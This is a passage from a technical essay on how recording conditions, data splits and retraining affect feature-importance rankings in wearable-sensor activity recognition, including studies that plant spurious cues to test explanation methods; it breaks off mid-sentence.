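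Magnetic objects could also provide cues. Benos and colleagues filled the heavy crates with weight plates. They do not give the material, but such plates are often cast iron, which distorts the magnetic field around it. The researchers suggest that the wrist sensors ranked higher than in their previous study because people move differently with heavier loads. If the plates were iron, the wrist magnetometers may also have detected the metal, which a crate of fruit would not contain. The robot's metal and motors could likewise provide a magnetic cue at the place where people put the crate down, and all five top channels for placing are magnetometers.

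Benos and colleagues also note that magnetometers dominated in that previous study. This only weakly supports the claim about core movements, because they cite the same study for the details of the field sessions. A different model trained on the same course would learn the same relation between heading and crate.

A worker in an orchard may carry a crate in any direction. If the classifier relies on heading, it could label someone carrying a full crate outward as walking without one, and the robot would fail to offer help. The recordings are public, so researchers could start by plotting the y-axis readings over a single run, but they would need to test the classifier with the course reversed to determine whether it relies on heading.

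### When both directions have the same label

Walking direction affects magnetometer readings. In *Towards Physical Activity Recognition Using Smartphone Sensors*, Shoaib, Scholten and Havinga (2013) asked a participant to walk along a corridor and back. The readings on one axis were positive on the way out and negative on the way back.

Here both directions had the same label but gave readings of opposite sign, so a classifier that used the average reading had to learn two very different values for the same activity. The researchers tested each phone sensor separately on four men who did six activities, and the magnetometer performed worst overall. They attributed this to the sensor's dependence on direction, which led the classifiers to overfit, or learn details of the training data that did not carry over to the test windows.

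On the Greek course, each direction probably coincided with its own set of labels. If so, a classifier's dependence on direction would raise accuracy instead of lowering it, at least in a test on the same course. So a good result with a magnetometer doesn't show that the classifier no longer depends on direction.

Shoaib and colleagues suggested taking the absolute value of the readings before computing features. On a horizontal axis, this gives the same values for both directions along a corridor. The values still depend on heading, because an axis that reads 26 or −26 µT in a north-south corridor reads zero in an east-west one.

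The group later tried other features in *Fusion of Smartphone Motion Sensors for Physical Activity Recognition* (Shoaib, Bosch and colleagues, 2014), a study with ten men and seven activities. They replaced the mean and standard deviation with the variance, the root mean square and the number of times the signal crossed its own average. With these features, the magnetometer's results improved by an average of 13% for walking and 24% for jogging. They stayed about the same for cycling, walking downstairs, sitting and standing, and fell by 8% for walking upstairs.

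The improvement for walking and jogging supports the view that direction had caused trouble there. But the new features are only partly independent of direction. The root mean square follows the relation

(root mean square)² = mean² + variance

so it loses the sign of the average reading but keeps its size. For someone who sits still, the variance is close to zero and the root mean square is almost exactly the absolute value of the reading. It can still distinguish a chair that faces north from one that faces east.

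This may matter for a surprising result in the first study. With a phone in the trouser pocket, the magnetometer alone recognised 98% to 99% of sitting windows and 92% to 99% of standing windows, depending on the classifier, compared with 24% to 87% for walking upstairs. The change in thigh angle presumably explains this partly. However, the magnetometer also did poorly on the arm, wrist and belt except for sitting and standing, and a belt hardly tilts between the two.

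The volunteers sat and stood in their own offices for three to five minutes at a time. Anyone who sat facing a desk and stood facing another direction would have produced a different compass heading for each posture. Shoaib and colleagues also split the windows into training and test sets without keeping each person's data together, so windows from the same person in the same chair could appear in both sets.

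### Place as a cue and as useful information

Magnetometer readings vary from room to room as well as with heading, because steel in walls and appliances bends the magnetic field. *Position-Aware Indoor Human Activity Recognition Using Multisensors Embedded in Smartphones* (2024) deliberately used this variation. Three volunteers simulated six household activities in one flat while a phone recorded acceleration, rotation, the magnetic field and light brightness.

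A neural network identified the room correctly in 77% of test windows from the magnetic field alone, and in 90.5% when it also had the light readings. The researchers then combined this network with one that used motion:

| Information used | Activity accuracy |
|---|---|
| Motion | 69.4% |
| Motion and magnetic field | 71.2% |
| Motion, magnetic field and light | 83.1% |

Most of the improvement came after the researchers added light readings. Light differs between rooms, but it also depends on lamps, the weather and whether the phone is face up. The researchers recorded extra walks through each room by day and by night to train the part of the network that recognises rooms.

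The script tied activities closely to rooms. The volunteers ate only in the dining room and cooked only in the kitchen, while bathroom use and laundry both took place in the bathroom. Someone who knew only the room and guessed its most common activity would be right for 100 of the 130 labelled recordings, or 77%, by the formula for accuracy from a condition alone. That is higher than the 69.4% the network achieved from motion, although the network's figure is based on windows rather than recordings, and some recordings supplied more windows than others.

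Place can be a valid cue for activity. If a system monitors one elderly person in one flat, being in the kitchen is evidence of cooking, and a developer may be glad to use it. The system would still make mistakes when the person does something in an unusual place, such as eating a meal at the desk. It would also have trouble in a different flat, because the network learned the magnetic pattern of one kitchen and other kitchens have different patterns. A high importance score for the magnetometer would be correct in both flats and would not reveal this problem.

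Some recent work uses raw magnetometer readings simply to raise accuracy. Silva Zendron et al. (2025), in *Enhancing human activity recognition with machine learning*, combined them with accelerometer readings to recognise five activities and reported an accuracy of 90.1%. Their data come from 25 volunteers who carried a phone in the front trouser pocket in various places in Covilhã, Portugal. This variety is better than a single course because staircases in different buildings face different ways. But if each volunteer mostly used one staircase, its direction would still predict stair climbing for that person, and a model that can also recognise the wearer could use it.

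### Where the device is

In the flat, the script also determined how volunteers handled the phone. They held it while they walked to a table and sat down, then put it on the table to eat or work, so from then on the motion sensors recorded a phone lying still. The network that used only motion labelled 21% of the eating windows as desk work, which is understandable, because neither chewing nor typing moves a phone on a table much.

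Such a network can learn to recognize that someone walked to a table and put down a phone. The signals would be nearly the same if the person then left the room instead of eating. The accelerometer would get a high importance score for "eating", and the score would be faithful to the model, but it would reflect a habit that the instructions had created in the volunteers. The signals would be quite different for people who keep the phone in a pocket during meals.

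Small differences in how a device sits can also become cues. In their first study, Shoaib and colleagues started the recording, attached four phones to the participant, and took them off after the activity. They cut out the disturbed signal at the beginning and end. But if they reattached the phones for each activity, each participant's phones sat at slightly different angles from one activity to the next.

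Such differences are large enough for a classifier to use. If a phone on a belt tilts 5 degrees further for one activity than for another, the reading on an axis that was horizontal changes by about 0.09 g (sin 5°). The mean reading on that axis then shows which attachment a window came from. Four participants and six activities would give only 24 attachments for each phone, and each attachment would correspond to a single activity.

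This cue would show up in the mean acceleration, which is also a good measure of posture, so a high ranking for that feature would not seem odd. To weaken the link between angle and activity, researchers could reattach the device several times during each activity, or leave it in place for the whole session so that all activities share the same angle.

### Order and time

A fixed order of activities ties each one to a part of the session. If volunteers do seven activities for one minute each, always in the same order, the time since the session began identifies all seven. A decision tree can classify them using six thresholds on that time, without any motion data.

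In *Interpretable Human Activity Recognition With Temporal Convolutional Networks and Model-Agnostic Explanations*, Bijalwan, Manan Khan and colleagues (2024) tested a network on seven activities by fivefold cross-validation, in which each fifth of the data serves once as the test set. Kundu and colleagues report in their review that LIME consistently gave weight to time and orientation angles, so the network may have used recording conditions as cues for the activity label. They describe the data as the researchers' own but do not explain what "time" measures.

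The 2024 study probably used Semwal and Bijalwan's public *human activities gait data set* or similar data, though this is not confirmed. The number of activities, the orientation angles and one of the researchers match. The dataset contains recordings of 25 people doing seven activities: jogging, normal walking, walking on the heels, walking on the toes, going upstairs, going downstairs and sit-ups. Its columns include three orientation angles and a time in seconds, which Semwal and Bijalwan define as a time stamp.

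If "time" is this column, how much it reveals about the activity depends on when the clock starts. A clock that runs through the whole session would reveal the order of the activities. A clock that restarts with each activity would reveal only how long the recording has been going, which could still help a little, because a reading of 50 seconds rules out any activity that nobody recorded for more than 40 seconds. A clock that shows the date and time of day could also identify the session, and with it the volunteer.

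A model gets the rhythm of the steps from the sequence of readings and does not need to know when the steps began. A high importance score for a time stamp is therefore a good reason to remove it and train the model again.

The orientation angles deserve a similar check, because an accelerometer can supply only two of the three. An earlier paper on the same seven activities, *Wearable sensor-based pattern mining for human activity recognition* (2021), describes a sensor unit with a magnetometer. If the unit used the magnetometer to compute the third angle, that angle may contain the compass heading. If it summed gyroscope readings instead, the angle would depend on which way the sensor faced at the start, and small errors would build up during the recording. The review mentions that certain ranges of the angles supported certain activities, such as one range for jogging and going upstairs.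 Those ranges could reflect posture or the direction of a corridor or staircase.

Removing the clock does not always remove the timing information. The public dataset also has a column headed "T(°)", which is presumably the sensor's temperature. Electronics warm up after being switched on, so temperature can act as a rough clock. Slow drift in any other channel can do the same.

In the harvesting study, Benos and colleagues randomised the order of runs with empty and full crates, so fatigue or drift over the session could not consistently affect one load more than the other. They could not randomise the steps within a run, because a person has to pick up a crate before carrying it back, but they could have included return walks without a crate and outward walks with one.

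### Background in video

Video records much more of the surroundings than a wearable sensor does. Clips of swimming usually show a pool and clips of basketball usually show a court, so a classifier can learn to recognise the place and make little use of what the person is doing. Researchers call this scene bias. Benos and colleagues chose wearable sensors partly because earlier camera systems for farm work had performed poorly when the lighting or background changed.

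Suppose a collection has equal numbers of swimming and dancing clips. If 95% of the swimming clips show a pool and 95% of the dancing clips show a room, a model could classify 95% of the clips correctly from the background alone. But it would label someone dancing beside a pool as swimming. The test set would contain few such clips, so these errors would have little effect on the reported accuracy.

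Video makes the cue easier to notice in one way. The pool and the swimmer usually occupy different parts of the picture, so a heatmap that highlights the water but not the arms gives a viewer some reason to suspect that the model relies on the setting. A magnetometer channel, however, combines heading and torso tilt in one number, so it is impossible to tell from the channel's importance score how much of it belongs to each.

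Developers can remove background cues, such as a pool, by reducing the video to a skeleton, as in the networks for everyday actions and infant movements in the comparison of SHAP and Grad-CAM. But a skeleton can still preserve other recording conditions. If the camera filmed one activity from the front and another from the side, the positions of the shoulders and hips would reveal the camera angle.

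## How data splits and retraining change the ranking

Recording conditions also include the wearer. People differ in stride, pace and how they attach a phone, and a classifier can learn these habits along with the activities. The habits can raise its measured accuracy if the test set contains windows from people who are also in the training set.

### The wearer as a cue

Saeb, Lonini and colleagues (2017), in *The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning*, illustrate this with an invented diagnosis problem. Two healthy people always walk at 1.0 and 0.4 metres per second, and two people with Parkinson's disease at 0.6 and 0.2. Each person supplies ten records. If the researchers hold out one record at 0.4 metres per second, the training set still contains nine others at that speed, all from the same healthy person, so the model classifies it correctly. The same is true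 of every record, so accuracy is 100%. If the researchers hold out one person at a time instead, accuracy falls to about 50%, because speed hardly separates the two groups.

In that example, recognising the person is enough, since each person is either healthy or ill in every record. In most activity datasets each volunteer does every activity, so identity alone gives away nothing about the label. But it can help a classifier interpret another feature. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that two people wear a phone on the belt:

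| Wearer | Activity | Intensity of movement | Tilt of the phone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | Walking | 0.3 g | 5° |
| Anna | Climbing stairs | 0.2 g | 5° |
| Ben | Walking | 0.2 g | 15° |
| Ben | Climbing stairs | 0.1 g | 15° |

If the four rows are equally common, intensity alone gives an accuracy of 75%, because 0.2 g could mean either activity. Tilt alone gives 50%, the same as guessing. Together they give 100%, because you can tell from the tilt who produced the 0.2 g reading. Shuffling the tilt lowers accuracy by 25 percentage points, as with the seat sensor on the train, even though the angle of the belt is unrelated to climbing stairs.

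The same classifier does worse with new wearers. If someone moves like Anna but wears the phone like Ben, the classifier labels both activities as walking. Among new people whose gait and belt angle are unrelated, accuracy averages 75%, and shuffling the tilt doesn't change that average. For the same model, the permutation importance of tilt is 0.25 in a test on familiar people and zero in one on new people.

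A subject-wise split exposes this reliance on identity but does not stop the model from learning it. In *Using and understanding cross-validation strategies* (2017), a published exchange with Saeb and colleagues, Little writes that subject-wise testing does not fix the problem of identity. *HARENA* (2026), a benchmark for activity recognition on small devices, also notes that testing on new users reveals the loss of accuracy without reducing it.

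*IMU-Bench* (2026) reports that a public dataset mistakenly lists one participant under two numbers, and that its original split puts one copy in the training set and the other in the test set. Every model in the benchmark was most accurate on this participant, scoring 0.88 to 1.00, compared with 0.38 to 0.88 for the other five people in the test set. This may be because the models learned the person's habits, but if the two copies contain the same recordings, the models may have memorised those instead.

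### Windows that share readings

A random split can also put nearly the same stretch of signal on both sides. If windows contain L readings and each starts s readings after the last, two consecutive windows have this share of their readings in common:

(L − s) / L

UCI HAR uses windows of 128 readings that start 64 readings apart, so neighbouring windows share half their readings. In tenfold cross-validation with a random split, each neighbour of a test window has a 90% chance of being in the training set, and there is about an 81% chance that both are. When both are, the training set contains every reading in the test window, half of them in the window before and half in the window after.

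*Accountable and uncertainty-aware evaluation of sensor-based AI under distribution shift* (2026) reports results for windows with even more overlap, each starting 2 readings after the last. Increasing this step to 100 readings, with all other settings unchanged, lowered macro precision by a median of 0.256 in a random split. (Macro precision is the share of each label's predictions that are correct, averaged over the labels.) Some of this loss may be due to having fewer training windows, since the longer step leaves about a fiftieth as many.

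Windows can leak information between training and test sets even when they don't overlap. Someone who stands still for a minute produces many nearly identical windows, as Tello, Degeler and Lazovik (2024) point out in *Too Good To Be True*. They list 18 studies from 2017 to 2023 that cut recordings into sliding windows and then split the windows at random. In some of those studies, researchers also tested on new people and found lower accuracy, but attributed the whole drop to differences between people.

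An experiment with motion and door sensors in a single home suggests that leakage between windows can be just as important. Each window contained 30 sensor events and shared 29 with the next. Tello and colleagues trained a random forest to assign 16 labels. Its balanced accuracy, the average over the labels, was 93.5% with a random split and 55.6% when they kept all windows from each day together. For taking morning medicine, accuracy fell from 93% to 2%. The same household was on both sides of both splits, so differences between people can't explain much of the drop. Some of it may reflect real changes in routine from day to day.

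### Familiar people and new people

Bragança and colleagues measured the effect on accelerometer data from 59 people: the 30 volunteers of UCI HAR, 19 people from WISDM who had done all the activities, and the ten men whom Shoaib and colleagues had recorded with phones in five positions. They trained several types of classifier on features from windows of about 2.5 seconds. With k-fold cross-validation, which splits the data without regard to who was recorded, accuracy was 98%. When they held out one person at a time, the best accuracy was 85.37%.

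The two figures may describe different kinds of model. The same 98.0% average also appears in the researchers' results for personal models, each trained and tested on one person's data, using only the Shoaib dataset. For models trained on everyone's windows mixed together, the researchers provide a chart and describe the results as close to the personal ones, so the gap is probably about the right size.

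Other studies found gaps of a similar size. Rehman, Ali and colleagues (2024), in *Human Activity Recognition*, trained a random forest on PAMAP2, a dataset of household and sports activities. Its accuracy was 89% with k-fold cross-validation and 76% on new people. *HARENA* reports an average drop of ten percentage points, and also reports that the gains often credited to overlapping windows disappear when the test uses new people. On MHEALTH, Tello and colleagues report that balanced accuracy fell from 98.0% to 81.6% with a subject-wise split. Their subject-wise results for MHEALTH and PAMAP2 are identical to two decimal places on both measures, so one pair may be a copying error.

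Accuracy on new people also depends on which people are held out. In the Shoaib data, Bragança and colleagues' random forest labelled 90% of one held-out man's windows correctly but only 75% of another's. Accuracy with personal models ranged only from 97% to nearly 100%. Testing on only two people, as Tello and colleagues and Kurniawan and colleagues did with MHEALTH, can therefore make accuracy look too high or too low.

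In most of its errors on new people, the classifier confused walking with going up or down stairs. It still recognized sitting and standing well. This fits the idea that it had relied on personal gait.

The lower accuracy is the relevant one for a product that has to work for strangers. A watch that first learns its owner's movements should be tested on the same person it was trained on. *Fifty-Two Shades of Pig* (2026), an audit of 128 standard time-series datasets, makes this point about tasks in general and reports 41 datasets whose test set was not independent of the training set. Bragança and colleagues consider k-fold cross-validation acceptable for personal models. But if the split is random, neighbouring windows still end up in both the training and test sets, so 98% probably overstates the accuracy for the same person on another day.

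### Did the split change the features?

Bragança and colleagues also argue that the split changes which features a model uses. They trained a random forest on UCI HAR, this time with all 561 features, and compared SHAP rankings from a single holdout split and from cross-validation:

- Of the 20 leading features, 17 were the same in both rankings.
- Feature 53, which is based on gravity along the phone's x-axis, contributed more to "walking upstairs" with the holdout and more to "laying" with cross-validation.
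- For single predictions on volunteer 9, up to half of the ten leading features differed.

They conclude that a classifier that has learned a person's patterns can select the features that suit that person, which raises its accuracy in cross-validation.

The comparison does not use the leave-one-person-out models that produced the 85.37%, and the researchers don't say whether the holdout kept each person's windows together. It probably did, because UCI HAR comes with a split that puts 21 volunteers in the training set and nine, including volunteer 9, in the test set. If the researchers split the windows at random instead, both rankings came from models trained on windows from every volunteer, and the comparison gives no evidence about identity.

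The explanation has a problem even with a subject-wise holdout, because training doesn't depend on how researchers will test the model. Both training sets contain many windows from each person included, so both forests had the same opportunity to learn personal habits. The forests differ in whose habits they could learn, and their SHAP values may also come from different windows.

The details don't fit the explanation well either. For standing, accuracy was similar under both methods but the leading features differed, so the ranking can change without a gain in accuracy. Feature 53 shows the opposite of the pattern the researchers suggest. Gravity along one axis separates lying from standing for everyone who wears the phone at the waist, yet the model relied on this difference more in cross-validation, where the researchers expected more person-specific features.

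Correlation between features may explain much of the change. Bragança and colleagues mention similar shifts in features 41 and 57. In the dataset's feature list, features 41, 53 and 57 are the mean, minimum and energy of gravity on the same axis. Gravity hardly changes within a window, so the three contain almost the same information, and which of them a tree uses for which activity can depend on chance.

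A better test would be to train one forest on 20 volunteers, keep back some of their complete recordings, and compute permutation importance separately on windows from those recordings and from the other ten volunteers. A feature that scored much higher on the training volunteers, like the tilt in Anna and Ben's case, would be a good candidate for an identity cue. SHAP values are less suitable because they measure changes in the output whether or not the output is correct.

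### How much a ranking changes by chance

Bragança and colleagues also did not report how much the ranking changes when only the forest's random seed is different.

A study from another field gives a rough yardstick. In *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification*, Balfaqih and Arief (2026) retrained six types of model on 20 random splits of shipping data with 47 features. They measured the overlap between two lists as the number of shared features divided by the number in either list. For the top five SHAP features, the overlap between two random forests averaged 0.76. By this measure, two lists of 20 with 17 features in common have an overlap of 17/23, or 0.74.

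Five features out of 47 are not directly comparable with 20 out of 561, but we should expect more features to swap ranks in UCI HAR because it contains so many near-duplicate features. A difference of three features in 20 is not evidence that the split affects the ranking until someone measures how often two forests trained on the same split differ by that much.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) separates the effect of random seeds from the effect of data splits. The researchers trained 50 models on the same data with different seeds, and the order of 23% of feature pairs was unstable even on a fixed test set. When each model also had its own split, 37% of pairs were unstable.

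Rankings can be very stable. In *Interpretable Machine Learning for Football Performance Analysis* (2026), the average rank correlation between training runs on data from elite leagues was 0.990 for random forests and 0.909 for neural networks. Some parts of a ranking can be more stable than others. Across 100 retrained models in *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management* (2025), one feature came first 96 times and second four times, while the ranks of features in the middle varied a good deal. In *Multi-Level Distributional Entropy from Flow Summary Statistics for Explainable Network Intrusion Detection* (2026), rank correlations between folds were 0.84 to 0.94 across all features but 0.57 to 0.66 within a small group of related ones.

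Rankings for single predictions need their own baseline for comparison. *Local MDI+* (2025) notes that forests that differ only in their random seed can rank different features highest for the same example, so the changes for volunteer 9 could also be due to chance.

### A range across equally good models

Retraining shows how much a ranking varies under one training procedure, but other procedures may produce models that are just as accurate and use different features. Statisticians call this the Rashomon effect. In the shipping data, the six model types differed in accuracy by at most four percentage points, but the overlap between their top five features averaged only 0.44. Balfaqih and Arief also found that removing a model's top five features changed its predictions about four times as much as removing five random ones, so the models probably did rely on different features.

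Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, propose reporting a range that covers all good models. They start with the reliance of a single model:

reliance on a feature = error with the feature's values shuffled / error on the intact data

A reliance of 1 means that shuffling makes no difference, and 2 means that it doubles the error. Next, they choose a class of models, a reference model and a tolerance ε. The Rashomon set contains every model f in the class that satisfies

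error of f ≤ error of the reference model + ε

Model class reliance is the range from the lowest to the highest reliance in this set.

For example, suppose again that the outcome is x₁ plus noise, and that x₂ has no effect of its own but has a correlation of 0.9 with x₁. All three quantities have a variance of 1 (the noise included). These linear models all have an error within 10% of the best:

| Model | Average squared error | Reliance on x₁ | Reliance on x₂ |
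|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 1.00 | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.3x₁ + 0.7x₂ | 1.10 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| 1.7x₁ − 0.7x₂ | 1.10 | 6.0 | 1.8 |

In the second model, x₂ ranks first. Across all linear models within this tolerance, reliance on x₁ ranges from about 1.2 to 6.1. Every good model must rely on x₁ a little, but the data don't determine how much. Fisher and colleagues also define a version of reliance based on conditional shuffling, which usually gives values closer to 1.

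They applied the method to COMPAS, a commercial score that courts in the United States use to estimate the risk of reoffending. Its formula is secret, so they built models that predict the score from public records of 3,373 defendants in Florida. With a tolerance of 10%, the results were:

| Features | Reliance of the reference model | Range across good models |
|---|---|---|
| Race and sex | 1.09 | 1.00 to 1.56 |
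| Age, prior offences and felony charge | 2.78 | 1.77 to 3.61 |

The ranges don't overlap, so the order of the two groups holds for every good model in the class, which the reference model alone could not show. When the researchers allowed for sampling error, the ranges widened to 1.00–1.73 and 1.62–3.96, which overlap slightly. To apply the result to COMPAS itself, they must assume that at least one good model in their class relies on these features, or on unmeasured stand-ins for them, as much as COMPAS does.

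Exact ranges are available only for some types of model. Fisher and colleagues describe the calculation for neural networks as an open problem. A developer can train many networks with different seeds, splits and settings, keep those within the tolerance, and report the lowest and highest importance scores. The true range may be wider, because training may not produce some of the good models.

A moderate number of models can give a much more informative feature ranking than one model. *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (2025) compares feature rankings from different numbers of small, near-optimal decision trees. On a banking dataset, the ranking from the single best tree had a Kendall's tau correlation of −0.22 with the ranking from at least 10,000 trees, where 1 means the same order and −1 means the reverse. The ranking from the best 100 trees had a correlation of 0.64 with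 the ranking from the larger set, and both had the same top five features.

Software can also display the results in different ways. *From Sequential Nodes to GPU Batches* (2026) plots each feature's lowest, highest and average reliance over a pool of 1,000 models. In its simulated example, two correlated features substituted for each other and received similar scores. *Equally Good, Yet Different* (2026) describes a dashboard that shows the reference model's top three features next to the features that most often rank highest among the near-equal models. *Doctor Rashomon and the UNIVERSE of Madness* (2025) mentions reporting the whole distribution of scores, which shows whether an extreme score is common or comes from a few unusual models.

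For UCI HAR, a useful report might give the range of ranks for gravity on the x-axis, such as second to ninth across 50 forests whose accuracy on new people was within one percentage point of the best. (These numbers are invented.) It should rank features 41, 53 and 57 as a group, because their individual ranks will vary widely even if every forest relies on gravity.

### One trained model or the task

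Someone who wants to know what the classifier on a particular watch depends on doesn't need a range of scores across models. That classifier's score for feature 53 describes it accurately even if a retrained one would use feature 41 instead. Repeated training runs are needed to show that classifiers trained this way rely on gravity. To show that recognising these activities requires gravity, we need evidence about every good model, such as a lowest reliance among them that is well above 1.

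The conclusions that importance scores support also depend on who is in the test set. *When 10,000 Windows Are Not 10,000 Tests* (2026) distinguishes between performance on the recorded windows, on future recordings of the same people, and on new people. It warns that overlapping windows are not independent tests. To estimate the uncertainty of an importance score for new wearers, researchers should therefore resample whole people, because thousands of windows from two volunteers still show only how those two people walk.

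The choice of split also affects which models count as equally good. With a random split of Anna and Ben's windows, a model that uses tilt is 100% accurate and one that ignores it is 75% accurate, so every model in a narrow Rashomon set relies on tilt. In a test on new people, a model without tilt does just as well, and the lowest reliance falls to 1. A researcher who used only the random split could wrongly conclude that the task requires tilt.

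A subject-wise split does not have the same effect on a cue that all volunteers share. Heading would be such a cue if the harvesting course always ran in the same direction.

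## Whether a ranking can reveal a cue that nobody suspected

Testing a classifier on new people does not reveal a cue that all volunteers share, such as the direction of the course. Some developers hope to find such a cue with a feature ranking instead. This works only if the scores single out the cue and whoever reads them realises that it is not part of the activity. Either step can fail, especially when nobody knows what to look for.

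### What the impossibility theorem rules out

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024), in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution*, asked what can be inferred about a model from its feature scores. Their main theorem covers scores that are complete and linear, such as Shapley values and Integrated Gradients. Complete scores add up to the difference between the model's output for the window and its average output for the baseline data. With linear scores, if one model's output is the sum of two other models' outputs, its scores are the sums of theirs.

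The theorem also assumes that the model comes from a fairly flexible class, in which behaviour close to one window does not determine behaviour further away. Neural networks easily meet this condition. Suppose someone uses the scores to answer a yes-or-no question about the model's behaviour close to the window, such as whether a slight turn would change the output. In the worst case,

sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

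where sensitivity is the chance of answering "yes" when the right answer is yes, and specificity is the chance of answering "no" when it is no. Tossing a coin gives a total of exactly 1, so the scores cannot guarantee a better answer than guessing.

Completeness causes much of the problem. If heading is the only feature that a model can use, its score has to equal the whole difference between the two outputs, whatever the model does in between. Suppose the baseline is a jogger facing north and the window shows one facing east. Four invented models could give these outputs for "jogging":

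| Model | Facing north (0°) | At 80° | Facing east (90°) | Score for heading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| D | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |

Heading has the same score in models A and B, but a ten-degree turn has no effect on A and reduces B's output from 1 to 0. Heading scores zero in both models C and D, although C does not use it and D depends on it strongly, so a zero score does not prove that a model does not use heading. Bilodeau and colleagues show that the same limit applies to identifying spurious features.

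The theorem describes the worst case, and trained networks may rarely behave like model D. It does not cover linear models, in which a single weight describes a feature's effect everywhere, or permutation importance, which is not complete in this sense. A gradient also still correctly describes the effect of a very small change.

The example also depends on scoring a single window. A developer who scored model D on joggers facing many directions would find nonzero scores for some of them, including 0.5 for a jogger at 80 degrees. But if every volunteer jogged due east, the recordings would contain no windows of joggers facing other directions. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and answering it by running the model repeatedly, which they say can outperform many complex attribution methods.

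*The Attribution Impossibility* proves a different limit, on the ranking of correlated features. In its simulations, two correlated features with equal effects swapped places between trained models nearly half the time, under both versions of SHAP tested. If a classifier can learn to recognize jogging equally well from heading or step rhythm, chance may decide which one ranks higher.

### Cues planted in pictures

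Researchers test how often explanations fail by planting a cue in the training data, training a model that depends on it, and checking whether the explanations reveal it. The best-known tests use pictures and are several years old.

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) used a network to sort hand X-rays into five bone-age groups. They pasted a hospital tag onto every X-ray in the youngest group. In other versions, the cue was a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. They repeated the tests with knee X-rays and photographs of dogs.

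To confirm that a network had learned the cue, the researchers added the cue to pictures that lacked it. They counted the network as dependent on the cue if more than 85% of those pictures switched to the cue's class. A normal network had to stay below 10% for every cue.

They then compared heatmaps from four methods: the plain gradient, SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of the picture), Integrated Gradients and Guided Backprop (which discards negative signals on the way back through the network). Their measure was structural similarity, where 0.2 to 0.4 means that two heatmaps look weakly alike, 0.5 to 0.7 moderately alike, and above 0.75 very much alike. The results for the tag on hand X-rays were:

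| Heatmaps compared | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided Backprop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependent network on tagged X-rays, and an ideal map of the tag | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Normal network on tagged X-rays, and the same ideal map | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Dependent and normal networks on untagged X-rays | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

In the top row, the examiner suspects the tag and looks at X-rays that have one. The heatmaps highlight the tag fairly well, but they also highlight it to some extent for a normal network that doesn't depend on it, so an examiner could raise a false alarm. Guided Backprop was the best at finding the tag and the most prone to false alarms.

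The bottom row represents an examiner who does not know about the tag and has only untagged X-rays. If the dependent network's heatmaps look normal, the examiner has no reason to look closer. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the methods do not reveal an unknown cue, but only Guided Backprop's 0.75 clearly fits that conclusion. By their own scale, the other three methods' maps were only weakly alike, so the maps had changed.

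This difference would still be hard to use. The examiner would need a normal network for comparison and would have to know how much the heatmaps of two normal networks differ. Even then, the examiner could not tell from the difference alone that the tag was the cause. With the blurred background, all four methods performed poorly even when the researchers knew what to look for.

The conclusion is disputed. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) claims in its subtitle that some explanations may be effective for detecting unknown spurious correlations, and it proposes a way to compare all types of explanation on this task.

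Adebayo and colleagues also tested people. They asked 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). One group knew that the classifier might rely on spurious signals and the other did not. The median ratings for a classifier that relied on a planted cue were:

| Explanation shown | Not warned | Warned |
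|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad heatmaps | 3 | 3 |
| Most influential training pictures | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 3 | 2 |

Explanations made people more cautious, since the unwarned groups gave a 3 instead of a 4. But a 3 is not a rejection, and people who saw influential training pictures also gave a normal classifier a 3. Only warned participants who saw concept scores rejected the dependent classifier. These scores measure how strongly a class depends on a concept the user has defined, so someone has to think of the cue before testing for it.

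### Making sure that the model uses the cue

A network may ignore a planted cue if it can recognise the object itself. Zhou, Booth and colleagues found in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2021) that this could undermine an earlier experiment in which the background always matched the animal. A network trained on those pictures could reach high accuracy from either the animal or the background alone, so nobody could say which one a correct heatmap should highlight.

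Zhou and colleagues solved this by changing the labels. They took photographs of two similar bird species, kept each label with probability r, and flipped it otherwise. A model that uses only the birds can then expect an accuracy of at most

max(r, 1 − r)

With r = 0.5, the birds give no information about the new labels. The researchers then altered only the pictures with a positive label by adding a watermark or noise, blurring part of the picture, or changing its brightness or hue. Any network that scored well above 50% had to be using the alteration.

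They trained 100 networks this way, and 70% of them reached a test accuracy above 95%. For these networks, nearly all the attribution should have fallen inside the altered area. SHAP came closest, with an average of 69%, but a random heatmap would have scored 40%, because the altered area covered 40% of the picture on average. Gradients, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM and LIME did worse overall, and no method was consistently close to 100%.

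The methods often did better when a watermark was present than when the network used its absence to predict the other label. SHAP also found large watermarks more easily than faint ones, although developers most need help with cues they can't see for themselves. Before anyone relies on a method, Zhou and colleagues recommend training a model that must use a known feature and checking that the method highlights it.

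In later work, researchers have continued to test cues they know about. In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025), researchers planted a patch in pictures of dogs and then put it on pictures of ships. As the share of patched training pictures rose, the highlighted pixels increasingly fell on the patch. For *Learn to Rank* (2026), researchers added a small white circle to every training picture of sunglasses. The first heatmap highlighted ordinary features of the object, and the highlights moved onto the circle only as the software refined the map over five steps. Someone who saw only the first map would have had little reason to suspect the circle.

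### Cues planted in sound and time series

Adebayo and colleagues left open whether their findings apply to time series. A brief search found no experiment in which researchers planted a cue in wearable recordings and tested whether a feature ranking revealed it. The closest studies use other signals.

Ibarra, Cantu and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient-based Model Shortcut Detection for Time Series Classification*, added a spike to the first reading of every training example in one class. They used two-class datasets from the UCR archive, a standard collection of time series. One of these, GunPoint, tracks people's hands as they draw a gun or point a finger. The test data had no spikes, and accuracy on GunPoint fell from 90% to 49%.

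Their detection method averages the gradient of the model's error at each moment over all the examples in a class, ignores the sign of the result, and computes

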